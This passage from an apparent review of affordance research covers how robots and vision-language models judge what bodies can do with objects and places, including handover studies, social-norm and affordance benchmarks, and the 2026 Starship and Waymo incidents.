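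The network converts the picture into a set of features z and the body label into a scale γ and a shift β. It then predicts the contact point from γz + β, so the same picture can produce different points for a hand and a gripper. Wright tested it on mugs, bottles, bowls, knives and scissors. The best version had 25% less error than the same network without the label.

Without the label, the network can face two correct answers for the same object, much as a depth model does at a window, where two distances are both correct. If people pick up a mug by the handle and the gripper takes it by the rim, training that penalises squared error favours a point in between, where neither may get a grip. The label solves this for two kinds of body, but it doesn't include how far the fingers open, so the network can't use it to determine whether a bottle is too wide for a particular gripper.

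*VAMOS* instead uses a separate scoring model for each robot. At the staircase and ramp described earlier, Guaman Castro and colleagues also tried ViPlanner, the best of the competing planners in their other tests. It got the four-legged robot to the top every time but never the wheeled robot. The scores also helped a single robot in an unfamiliar place, where *VAMOS*'s planner sometimes proposed paths straight through obstacles. With scoring, success rose from two runs in ten to six. *Affordance-Conditioned Decision Making* (2026) describes a method that has no separate scoring step and uses colour and depth images to predict positions the robot can move to, whereas most navigation maps mainly record where things are.

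### Sitting down in a simulated body

General vision-language models get no practice with a particular body. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Meta, put nine of these models in control of a simulated human body in 41 virtual houses. Before each half-second of movement, the model received a picture from the body's viewpoint and a text record of its recent steps. It chose a command, such as walking a set distance, turning by a set angle or sitting down at a set height. Separate software carried out the movement and kept the body balanced, so a failure was evidence of a poor choice of command.

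In 597 of the 1,218 episodes, the task was to find a bed, sofa or toilet and sit on it. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1, succeeded in 16.8% of these. Across all the episodes, the target came into Gemini's view in 69.9% and the model reported seeing it in 64.9%, so recognition was not the main difficulty.

Across the nine models, there were 726 episodes in which the body stopped within 20 centimetres of the seat. In 513 of them (71%) it still failed to sit. The causes were as follows:

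- in 58% of the failures, the body sat down in empty air;
- in 19%, the model never gave the command to sit;
- in 14%, the body landed on the wrong object or the floor;
- in 9%, the body touched the seat but then moved off it.

So in roughly 300 episodes, the model brought the body to a real seat and sat it down where there was nothing underneath. A body can sit on a sofa only from the right spot, with its back to it. Once the body turns round, the sofa is out of view, and the model has to work out from its text record where the seat is. A person would feel the edge of the sofa against their legs, but the simulation gave no touch signal. Siyao and colleagues accept that this missing signal, rather than a missing ability in the models, might be the cause. The 20-centimetre rule was also generous, because it measured the distance to a box around the whole piece of furniture, so a body standing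 beside the armrest could count as having arrived.

The model did much better when it checked each command before carrying it out. In the standard setup, a separate prompt made it check, for example, that the seat would be directly behind the body after a turn. In a smaller trial of 100 episodes with the open model Gemma 4, removing these checks cut the success rate for sitting from 18.9% to zero and the rate for reaching the target from 27% to 2%.

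The simulated body also collided with something in 35% to 51% of steps, depending on the model, most often with its legs or feet. In some episodes, the model kept directing the body to walk into an obstacle that was in plain view.

### Routes for five different bodies

Engineers can find a simulated robot's limits by letting it fail thousands of times, but they can't do that with a wheelchair user, so the software has to work from a description of the user's abilities, called a capability profile. CapNav tests whether vision-language models can use such profiles.

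The test covers 473 trips in 45 indoor scenes scanned from real buildings. Su and colleagues combined each trip with five profiles to make 2,365 questions. The model receives a video tour or a set of frames from it, a list of places in the building, the trip and the profile. It must decide whether the trip is possible, list the places along the route and, if the trip is impossible, explain why. Annotators found the correct answers by steering a three-dimensional shape with each body's dimensions through the scans.

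The table shows how often a route existed for each body and the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall.

| Profile | Main limits | Trips with a possible route | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with no motor disabilities | None in these buildings | 100% | 86.0% |
| Four-legged robot | Can't operate doors or lifts | 97% | 61.2% |
| Sweeping robot | Needs a flat floor | 57% | 70.9% |
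| Wheelchair user | Can't use stairs, needs room to pass and turn | 48% | 65.5% |
| Humanoid robot | Can't use stairs, needs 0.9 m of clearance | 22% | 54.5% |

The score is the average of four parts: whether the model correctly judges if the trip is possible, whether the places on its route connect, how much of the route the body can get through, and whether its explanation of an impossible trip matches the annotators'. The 13 models, tested in November 2025, scored an average of 57.83% for the unrestricted adult and 39.12% for the humanoid robot.

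Part of this gap comes from how often "yes" is the right answer. The researchers score the yes-or-no judgement by F1, which combines precision and recall. A model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect F1 for the adult but only about 36% for the humanoid, and about 79% over all five profiles. Only three of the 13 models beat that overall score by more than two points, so for most of them F1 is weak evidence that they took the body into account.

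Four people also answered 20 questions each. They scored between 49% and 75%, with an average of 60.59%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.18%, and three other models beat the human average, but none of the four beat the best person. An average of only four people is imprecise, but it shows that the task is hard for people too. Two models designed for spatial reasoning did much worse, at 30.15% and 37.39%. A program that moved between places at random scored 29.35%.

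All the models were much better at spotting stairs and door sills than at spotting narrow passages or a lack of turning space. A model can identify stairs from their appearance, and the profile indicates whether the robot or user can climb them. To tell that a passage is too narrow, the model has to estimate its width and compare it with the size of the robot or user. Narrow passages were also common, affecting 438 of the questions, compared with 520 for stairs, 82 for sills and 28 for turning space.

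The models rarely misread the profile. Of 1,500 sampled answers, only ten contradicted it, while 191 ignored a dimension such as the width of a door, 418 reported obstacles that weren't there, and 659 contained routes that joined places with no direct connection or had the wrong start or end. A model may therefore repeat correctly that the humanoid needs 0.9 metres and still misjudge the gap in the video. The camera's height provides a clue to the gap's width. The camera was 1.5 metres above the floor, so a gap of 0.9 metres is 0.6 camera heights wide, a ratio like the body-scaled ones in the previous section.

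Letting a model reason at length before answering raised its score by an average of 6.87 points, but increased the time per answer from 15 seconds to 124. That delay might be acceptable when planning a route in advance, but not for a robot already approaching a doorway. Showing models more frames of the video mostly helped the stronger ones, and it led some to report more obstacles that weren't there.

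Su and colleagues also expanded the set of trips and further trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on it. The model's score rose from 45.26% to 55.18%, and it referred to dimensions more often. But its explanations of impossible trips became less accurate, and it often reported that narrow passages were blocked when the body would have fitted through. In the terms used earlier, the training replaced some false affordances with hidden ones. Such an error may only send a robot on a detour, but it may keep a wheelchair user who relies on the advice from ever going somewhere they could have reached.

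Newer models may do better, but the profile would still leave out a user's strength and how far they can move each joint, which can determine whether they can take an object from a robot. The profile describes the body's size, the heights it can climb and whether it can operate doors and lifts.

### Handing objects to people with limited arm movement

Most research on handovers has assumed that the person can move both arms freely. Ardón, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints*, showed 259 people videos of a robot handing over an object in three ways:

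- **75 cm:** the robot held the object 75 centimetres from the person's body and gripped it anywhere.
- **50 cm:** it held the object 50 centimetres away and left free the part that the person needed for the next task.
- **To the hand:** it brought the object close to the person's hand and also left that part free.

The participants identified their own level of arm mobility from animations, then chose the method they preferred.

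| Arm mobility | People | 75 cm | 50 cm | To the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 179 | 23.5% | 73.7% | 2.8% |
| High to medium | 27 | 23.1% | 65.4% | 11.5% |
| Low to medium | 18 | 7.1% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
| Low | 35 | 3.2% | 16.1% | 80.7% |

In a simulation of the human arm, the average effort at the joints was 39 newton-metres for the 75-centimetre handover, 20 for the 50-centimetre one and 12 for delivery to the hand. Four in five survey respondents with low mobility preferred delivery to the hand, but almost nobody with high mobility chose it. A robot that minimised effort for everyone would therefore pick a method that most respondents didn't want. People with high mobility cared most about safety and comfort, while those with less mobility gave more weight to the robot doing most of the moving and to being able to use the object easily afterwards.

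The participants judged videos and did not take an object from a real robot. All but nine of them came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Even so, the preferences differ so much between the groups that a single handover distance is unlikely to suit everyone.

The planner behind the hand-delivery method accounts for both the robot's body and the person's. It chooses a grip that leaves the useful part of the object free and rules out positions that the robot's arm can't reach. It then searches for a position that keeps the object and gripper at a safe distance from the person while requiring the person to move their hand as little as possible.

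But moving an object closer can make it harder to take. Suppose someone's upper arm is 30 centimetres long and the distance from elbow to palm is 35. By the earlier formula, the palm is 65 centimetres from the shoulder when the arm is straight and about 46 when the elbow is bent at a right angle. If the elbow is stuck straight, the palm is always 65 centimetres from the shoulder, so the person has to pull the shoulder back or twist the trunk to take a mug at 46 centimetres.

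A general mobility level can't capture this, so Lagomarsino and Tassi (2025), in *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments*, describe each joint separately. Their model has one joint in the spine and seven in the arm. Each has a normal range, from q_min to q_max, and a severity w from 0 (full function) to 1 (complete impairment). If the joint starts at an angle q₀, the software limits it to the range between

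q_min + w(q₀ − 10° − q_min) and q_max − w(q_max − q₀ − 10°)

For example, an elbow might normally bend from 0° to 150° and start at 90°. With a severity of 0.5, the software assumes that it can move between 40° and 125°. With a severity of 1, the range shrinks to between 80° and 100°, which leaves 10° on either side of the starting angle for small adjustments and measurement error.

The software then calculates movements for the robot and the person together, as if they were one chain of joints. Its first priority is to bring the gripper and the hand to the same place without exceeding either one's joint limits. Its second is to move a joint less the more severely it is impaired. Lagomarsino and Tassi don't want the robot to do all the work, because people who stop using an impaired arm can lose more of its function. Encouraging the person to reach conflicts with the aim of minimising hand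 movement, since someone may prefer to have a mug brought to the hand but still benefit from reaching for it.

The researchers tested the method on ten healthy people between 1.58 and 1.93 metres tall, using rigid attachments to imitate an impairment. In one test, the participants stood with a locked elbow. They twisted their trunks and raised their shoulders to compensate when the robot used a handover point that suits an unimpaired person with the elbow at a right angle. In the other test, they sat with a blocked wrist, and the robot offered the object at the nearest point to the hand that cleared the armrest. Some, especially the taller ones, moved the arm too far forward and had to pull it back.

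The new method significantly reduced these compensating arm movements in both tests, and trunk movements in the standing test. Participants also reported less effort. But a locked elbow on a healthy person doesn't reproduce pain, weakness or tremor, and the researchers have not yet tested the method with people who have real impairments.

To plan such a handover, the robot needs to know several things about the user:

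- the lengths of the trunk, upper arm and forearm;
- how far each joint can still move, and how severe its impairment is;
- the user's posture at the start, including whether they are sitting;
- nearby obstacles, such as an armrest;
- what the user wants to do with the object afterwards.

In the experiment, a suit with motion sensors provided the body lengths and posture, and the researchers entered the severity of each impairment themselves. For a real user, the severity might come from a clinical assessment, but it can change over time. The software widens a joint's range if the user moves it further than the profile allows, but has no similar way to narrow the range if the user can't move as far as expected. A profile that overstates the user's mobility can therefore still lead the robot to hold a mug where the user has to overreach.

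## Uses and barriers that exist only by convention

A robot could have an exact profile of its user's body and an exact map of the street and still not know how to post the user's letter. It would also need to know that someone empties the box on the corner and delivers the letters. Gibson nevertheless counted posting a letter as an affordance, like standing on a floor or sitting on a ledge. He was arguing against the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka.

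### The dispute over the postbox

In 1935 Koffka wrote that a postbox "invites" the mailing of a letter, and called this pull its demand character. Because physics does not include such a pull, Koffka attributed it to the postbox as a person experiences it, not to the physical box in the street. The experienced postbox has its demand character only while the person has a letter to post.

Gibson rejected the idea that there are two postboxes. In his view there is only the real one, and it affords posting to anyone who writes letters in a community with a postal system. He wrote that anyone older than six knows the purpose of a postbox and where to find the closest one. He also rejected the idea of a separate cultural environment, because people make even their most elaborate artefacts out of natural substances.

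Robot software contains something like both Koffka's view and Gibson's. In *Wiring Matters*, the heatmap stops marking the mug once the robot is holding it, much as Koffka's postbox stops attracting someone who has posted their letter. A street map that shows every postbox, whether or not the robot is carrying a letter, is closer to Gibson's view. A robot needs such a map to plan an errand before it sets off.

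### Affordance or knowledge about an object?

A conventional affordance is a use or prohibition that exists only because a community maintains a practice. One objection is that this is just knowledge about an object under another name. Gibson's chapter gives the objection some support. Gibson argues that people need not classify a thing to perceive what it affords, but he also says that they perceive what a postbox affords when they identify it as a postbox. He adds that they are aware of what it affords even when it is out of sight and so sends no light to their eyes.

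However, people can be wrong about whether a box allows them to post a letter. If the postal service stops emptying a box but leaves it standing, the neighbours still believe that they can post letters there, but the letters never arrive. The box then has a false affordance. A working box in an unfamiliar colour has a hidden affordance for a tourist who mistakes it for a litter bin. In both cases, the postal service determines whether posting is possible, whatever anyone believes. Posting is therefore an affordance in the full sense, and a person or robot needs knowledge of the postal service to perceive it.

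The word "affordance" fits conventional prohibitions less well than conventional uses. When a pedestrian light turns red, the road is as easy to walk on as before. The light changes what pedestrians may do and what drivers expect them to do.

In *Canonical Affordances in Context* (2012), the psychologist Alan Costall calls the established use of an object its canonical affordance, and argues that this use is conventional and normative. A chair is for sitting on, even while someone is standing on it to change a light bulb, whereas a stone has many possible uses, none of which is *the* use of a stone. The idea could help a robot choose, from the many things it could do with a chair, the one people expect.

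A chair with a cracked leg is still meant for sitting, even though it will collapse under anyone who sits on it. Sitting is the canonical use of chairs in general, but whether a particular chair can support someone depends on that chair and that person. A robot that goes straight from the label "chair" to the action "sit" skips the safety check of whether the chair will hold.

Norman wanted to keep affordances and conventions separate. In the 1999 essay mentioned earlier, he argued that conventions are learned and shared within a group, and that people can ignore them but not physical constraints. His examples came from computer screens, where users had to learn what dragging a scroll bar does. The distinction is also useful for robots. A robot that is halfway across the road when the light changes should usually keep going, but if its software stored the red light as a wall, it might stop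 in the traffic.

Posting a letter is a difficult case for Norman because the physical act can't be neatly separated from the convention. Without the convention, posting is only pushing paper through a slot, which a disused box also affords. The postal service is part of what makes posting possible, so describing only the physical box would leave out the action people care about.

Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer (2016), in *Cultural Affordances*, tried to explain how culture and biology together shape what people perceive and do. *Exploring the Multi-Layered Affordances of Composing and Performing Interactive Music* summarises their distinction between natural and conventional affordances. A natural affordance depends on a reliable correlation in the environment that an agent can exploit, while a conventional one depends on shared expectations, norms and conventions. The two lie on a continuum,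 and Ramstead and colleagues hold that culture underlies both ends of it.

This explains intermediate cases such as a staircase, which relies on leg length but also on a habit of building steps to a standard height. But if all human affordances are cultural, the word "cultural" no longer distinguishes a postbox from a ledge, and an engineer needs that distinction to decide what a sensor can measure. Shared expectations are also not quite enough to make a postbox usable. Everyone in the street may expect someone to empty the disused box, but the letters still won't be delivered. A defender of the account could correctly reply that the postal workers no longer share the expectation, but then the box's use depends on whether particular people keep doing their jobs.

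### Low tables, shoe-free floors and red lights

Robots can meet conventions in at least three forms, and a mistake has different consequences in each.

| | Physically possible | What the convention adds | Likely result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low table | Kneeling at it or sitting on it | Which of these people in the household do | Unhelpful or offensive behaviour |
| A floor where people remove their shoes | Walking or rolling across it | Outdoor shoes stay at the door | A dirty floor, and possibly offence |
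| A red pedestrian light | Crossing the road | Pedestrians wait for the light to change | A collision |

People use low tables differently in different places. Gibson noted that in some cultures people habitually sit rather than kneel or squat. Suppose a robot has to serve tea at a table 35 centimetres high. In one home the guests kneel around it on cushions, and in another it stands in front of a sofa. The guests in both homes may have legs of the same length, in which case the body-scaled ratios from earlier are also the same. Those ratios correctly predict that an adult could sit on the table, but they don't show where each household will want its cups or whether the robot should fetch a chair.

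A shoe-free floor is physically passable, but visitors shouldn't walk on it in their shoes. A row of shoes, a mat or a small step at the entrance may indicate the rule, but none of these is conclusive, since people also leave muddy boots by the door in homes where guests keep their shoes on. The rule as people normally state it also doesn't mention wheels, although a resident who wants a clean floor would presumably object to a delivery robot whose wheels have been on the pavement. The robot would have to work from the rule's purpose, or ask.

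A red light blocks movement only by rule. Unlike the other two conventions, it changes from minute to minute and applies only to some road users. While it stops pedestrians, a bus may drive over the same strip of road.

An ordinary occupancy grid records none of these conventions and marks both the shoe-free floor and the crossing as free space. A cell could also store permission, but that entry would have to depend on who wants to enter the space and when.

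### Household objects from different regions

Before a robot can apply a household's conventions, it has to recognise the objects there. The best-known evidence that recognition accuracy varies by region is now dated. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), de Vries, Misra and colleagues tested six systems, including commercial services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world that records each household's income.

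The object-recognition systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate on objects from homes with a monthly income below $50 than on those from homes with an income above $3,500. Accuracy on objects from Somalia or Burkina Faso was 15 to 20 points lower than on objects from the United States. The researchers found two main reasons. Objects of the same kind can look different, and they can appear in different places, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. In one photograph from Nepal, several systems mistook bars of soap for food, such as bread or cheese. A household robot that made this mistake would be wrong about what the soap is for as well as what it is called.

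Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested nearly 100 models to see whether better ones had closed the accuracy gap between regions. They still found differences of 7 to 20 points, even for models trained on very large collections of captioned images. The gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Part of that increase is unsurprising, since a model that is wrong about nearly everything has little room for a gap, but it still means that the rise in average accuracy had not helped all regions equally.

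One cause was the choice of training data. Developers often kept only images with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) found that this made models worse on images from poorer households and on cultural knowledge. The loss didn't show up on popular benchmarks, and filtering raised scores on some of them. Training first on unfiltered data from around the world and then on English data improved cultural understanding without lowering scores on those benchmarks.

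Models have improved a great deal since, so the exact figures in these papers no longer describe the best ones. The finding about training data is more likely to last, because it concerns what a model has had the chance to learn. These tests also ask mostly what an object is, and a correct name doesn't settle how a given household uses it. Nayak, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, came closer to use. Their 2,378 questions about photographs from 11 countries covered food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions. The models of the time did well on North America and much worse on Africa. (A4Bench, which the next section covers, also includes cultural questions.)

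### Tests of social norms from a first-person view

Knowing a custom is different from acting on it in the middle of a task. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,853 short videos filmed from the viewpoint of someone taking part in the scene. The model has to choose what that person should do next and the reason for it. The norms include safety, privacy, politeness, cooperation and how close to stand to other people.

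Many of the questions are hard because norms conflict. If a hiking partner is stuck in mud, safety is a reason to keep back, and cooperation is a reason to step in and help. In the first published results, in early 2025, the best model was right 45% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The researchers reviewed a sample of wrong answers and found that most came from poor judgement about the norms and fewer from misperceiving the video.

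Newer models would probably score higher. The test has the model choose from a list, which is easier than acting. The model also never moves, so the test can't show whether it would detect that a rule applied while it was steering. Most of the norms in the test are common to many societies, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would adjust to a particular household or country.

The breakdown of errors is still useful because it separates detection failures from interpretation failures, which look the same from outside. A robot that drives past a "closed" sign may have missed the sign, or it may have detected it and not acted on what it means. Suppose its software detects 95% of such signs and responds correctly to 90% of those it detects, so it stops at 85.5% of them. Perfect detection would raise that to 90%, and perfect interpretation to 95%. In this example the company should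 work on interpretation first, but it couldn't learn that by counting the signs its robots drove past.

### The red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. The bus also hit the robot. The city's transport company, TLT, said that up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, misreports this figure as "at least nine".

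Starship said its robot had misread the signal. According to The Machine Record, the company attributed this to the lighting at night, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026) adds that the advertisement was behind the traffic light. It also reports that Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's chief operating officer, said the robot's light sensor had not worked properly.

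If this explanation is right, glare may have kept the robot from detecting the red light, or the robot may have detected a green light meant for vehicles and treated it as its own. Better colour recognition wouldn't fix the second error, because the robot would have mistaken whom the signal was for. The robot would not have misunderstood what red means in either case. There is also no sign of a cultural misunderstanding, since a red light means the same for pedestrians in Tallinn as in other cities. The explanation comes from the company, however, and a TLT board member said the police still had to establish what happened.

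Suppose a light is red half the time and a robot's software gets the colour right 99% of the time. When the software reports green, there is a 1% chance that the light is red. That is slightly above the earlier limit of 1/101 for a collision 100 times as bad as a needless stop, so even this detector is not quite reliable enough. Looking at the light for longer may not help, because an advertisement behind the signal that misled the software would still be there in the next hundred images.

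The calculation also has to include harm the robot causes without hitting anything. The reported injuries were to people on the bus who fell because the driver braked. A robot that counted only collision damage would set the penalty for crossing on red much too low. Other road users plan their movements assuming everyone will obey the signal, so breaking the rule can hurt people who never come near the robot.

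After the collision, Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction. Like Coco's rule about bus shelters, this avoids the difficult case, but only at that junction. Many others could also have an illuminated sign behind a traffic light.

The robot's actions after the collision raised a question about another convention. TLT said that the robot left before the police arrived, and that leaving the scene without meeting a road user's legal obligations may be an offence, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship said its data showed that the robot had moved to a safe place beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. IT之家 reports that the company put the wait at about ten minutes, after which the support team had the robot moved off the road. Both sides agree that the robot moved, so the dispute is over whether moving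 aside and waiting was enough.

### Closed freeway lanes in California

A freeway lane closed for construction may still be physically drivable. On a fast road, the gaps between cones are many times the width of a car, so a self-driving car that treated each cone only as an obstacle could steer between two of them into the closed lane. To stay out, its software has to treat the row of cones as a boundary.

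Waymo's robotaxis had trouble with such closures for much of 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) describes more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona from early April. The cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" and entered construction zones, some with work under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May, then updated its software to avoid construction zones and resumed freeway service later in the year.

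The problem came back, with at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to a recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

Waymo's next software update, on 6 November, was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins reports that three cars entered lanes marked off with cones a few days later, but it is unclear whether these were the Burlingame cars. Either they were, and one of the two dates is wrong, or they were different cars, and the update didn't prevent the error it was meant to reduce.

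On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department acted because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people and equipment were present, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

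These accounts don't settle whether the cars missed the closures or misunderstood them. "Did not recognize" could mean that the software never detected the sign, or that it detected a sign but didn't classify it as a closure. The second recall notice is also ambiguous, referring to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The notice about the flooded lane in San Antonio was clearer, stating that the car had detected the water. The cars' logs might show whether the software detected the cones and how it interpreted them, but the notices don't include the logs. Nothing suggests that local custom played a part. Waymo is an American company, and its cars had been driving on these freeways since the previous year.

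Two other incidents look more like failures to act on a conventional meaning, though neither proves it. On 6 November, highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which officers drive in front of traffic to slow it down. A Waymo tried to get past them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter says the footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it. Lidar can easily detect a large, opaque object like a patrol car, and the Waymo was steering around it. The software more likely failed to treat the slow patrol cars as an instruction to everyone behind them than failed to detect them.

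The other case involves police officers directing traffic by hand. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections with manual traffic control. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and that the cars had "failed to stay stopped" for officers' hand signals. This wording implies that the cars stopped at first. They may have detected the officer and then treated a pause in the gestures, or a clear road ahead, as permission to go.

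Potter says that to get the DMV's ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that they respond to them correctly.

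## What tests of vision-language models show

One test of vision-language models, A4Bench, covers glass, body size and convention, which have so far come up in separate studies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* with Gibson's examples of a glass barrier, a postbox and a ledge. They gave its 2,000 questions about pictures to 17 models and a group of people.

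In 1,282 of the questions, the answer depends on an object's shape, size or material. The other 718 cover affordances that are misleading, change over time, vary between cultures or vary between individuals. The questions and options call each object "this object", so a model can't answer from the name alone. Wang and colleagues score the answers by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it includes every right option and no wrong one.

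| Group of questions | Random guessing | 17 models | People (worst to best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, size or material (1,282) | 1.8% | 8.8–14.9% | 81.9–86.0% |
| Misleading (187) | 44.9% | 46.0–69.5% | 84.0–87.2% |
| Time-dependent (210) | 1.4% | 5.7–13.3% | 81.4–83.7% |
| Cultural (118) | 0.9% | 8.5–24.6% | 78.8–84.8% |
| Individual (203) | 0.1% | 1.0–12.3% | 76.0–81.7% |
| All (2,000) | 5.6% | 13.1–18.1% | 81.3–85.3% |

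(The sizes of the four smaller groups are inferred from the percentages.)

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the cultural and individual questions, with 29 and 25 correct answers. It did worst on the misleading ones, where it scored barely above chance.

Guessing works unusually well on the misleading questions, probably because many of them are yes-or-no questions. The whole test has about 156 yes-or-no questions, and a guesser gets half of them right. For this reason, Wang and colleagues leave the misleading group out of their average for the context-dependent questions, but they include it in the overall score. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro came first overall with 361 correct answers, 126 of them on misleading questions. Without that group, it would score 13.0% and fall behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came second overall and would score 14.7%.

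### Why the A4Bench scores are so low

The way the questions were written explains part of the gap between models and people. Experts drafted a question, tried it on a model and revised it until the model failed. This method lowers that model's score, and probably the scores of other models trained on similar data. The experts did not select questions that people got wrong. People also saw sample questions before they started, while the models saw none.

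Exact match widens the gap further. One question, apparently about a magnetic compass, has these options, slightly shortened:

- A: a tool for finding direction
- B: a tool for measuring precise time
- C: essential navigation equipment in the wilderness
- D: a tool for drawing accurate circles
- E: a small device that works by the Earth's magnetic field

The right answers are A, C and E. If a person picks all three and a model picks only A and C, the model's precision is 100%, because both of its choices are right, and its recall is 67%, because it found two of the three right options. The model judged four of the five options correctly, but under exact match it scores zero and the person gets full marks. Option E describes how a compass works, not what anyone can do with one, so a model that applied a strict definition of "affordance" could leave it out and lose the mark.

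The same thing happens across the whole test, as the next table shows.

| | Precision | Recall | Options judged correctly | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 93.0% | 94.2% | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 68.3% | 39.0% | 60.3% | 18.1% |
| Random guessing | 55.2% | 57.8% | 51.6% | 5.6% |

Exact match exaggerates the gap between Gemini and the best person, but the gap is still large when each option is scored separately. The best person scored 4.7 times as high as Gemini on exact match and judged about 1.5 times as many options correctly. Gemini judged only nine percentage points more of the options correctly than random guessing did, and its recall was lower than random guessing's because it picked too few options.

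Precision and recall also matter in different ways for a robot, because a right option the model misses is like a hidden affordance, while a wrong option it picks is like a false one. Exact match gives zero for either mistake. Gemini missed 61% of the right options, but about a third of the options it picked were wrong, which is more worrying for safety.

Models also pick too few options in tests unrelated to affordances. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,604 text questions with several right answers each. OpenAI's o3 had a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 81.2%, but it chose exactly the right set of answers on only 41.8% of questions. When the researchers told three models how many answers were right, which A4Bench does not do, the average share of questions they got exactly right rose from 33.0% to 54.0%. The researchers suspect that models learn to pick too few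 options from training and testing on questions with a single right answer.

The format can't explain why o3's precision on A4Bench was only 59.2%, though. Picking too few options lowers recall, but it wouldn't make the model pick more wrong ones. The lower precision must come from the questions, either because affordances are hard for the model or because the experts kept revising the questions until a model failed.

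### Misleading pillows and a thumbs-up

A4Bench's content is also less like Gibson's cases than its introduction suggests. The misleading items Wang and colleagues describe are look-alikes, such as a pillow that resembles a fire hydrant and a phone case that resembles a slipper. Mistaking the pillow for a hydrant is a labelling error, unlike mistaking a closed glass door for an open doorway. A good score on look-alikes would therefore be weak evidence that a robot could avoid glass.

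The cultural example is a thumbs-up, which means approval in some places and hails a taxi in others. A model has to know what the gesture means to understand it. A robot at a postbox or a shoe-free floor needs to know what people do with an object or a place, which may well be different knowledge. The individual example, a pushchair that can seat an infant but not an adult, is closer to Gibson's ledge.

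All 17 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores no longer show what the best models can do. *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026) reports a newer result from a simpler test, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged eight basic affordances with 81.1% accuracy. It scored 94.9% on whether things could roll, 76.9% on whether they could support something and 61.5% on whether they could be moved. These figures aren't comparable with A4Bench's, because this test scores each affordance separately and, judging by the percentages, seems to have only 39 items for each.

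A model trained on the same dataset reached 98.1%, perhaps partly because it had learned how the data's labellers used words like "movable". It is hard to say whether an object is movable without knowing who will move it.

Newer models still pick too few options when a question has several right answers. *DataVista* (2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, on questions about videos that present data. On one type of question, precision was 96.0% and recall was 83.8%, but exact match was 53.9%.

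### PAC Bench and the upside-down plate

A robot that is about to put food on a plate has to notice if the plate is upside down. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) tests whether models can judge such prerequisites. Its questions cover an object's properties (such as weight or hardness), the actions it allows, and the constraints that might prevent an action. The pictures include ordinary photographs, simulated scenes and views from a Unitree G1 humanoid robot.

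Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the best average for properties, at 49.4%. Llama 4 Scout had the best for affordances, at 40.9%, when a model got credit for naming just one right action. When models had to name all the listed actions, nearly every score fell to zero. But the list is debatable, because a single annotator chose the three most typical actions for each type of object. For a chair, these were sitting, climbing and putting things on it. A model that named propping a door open instead of climbing would fail the stricter test, although a chair can be used for that too.

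The models did worst on constraints. The paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the best average, 25.8%, although the individual scores in its table put Qwen 3 at about 31% on the same simulated scenes. Models almost never noticed that an object couldn't rest stably where the task required. When one block was holding up another, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer in nine of ten scenes viewed from the front, but in only three of the same ten viewed from the robot's position. That drop matters because a robot has to rely mainly on its own cameras, though ten scenes are too few for a precise estimate.

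Good results in simulation didn't carry over to real pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 9.4% and 18.8% on the humanoid's photographs. GPT-4.1 Mini failed every simulated constraint question but did best on the photographs, scoring between 18.8% and 24.5%.

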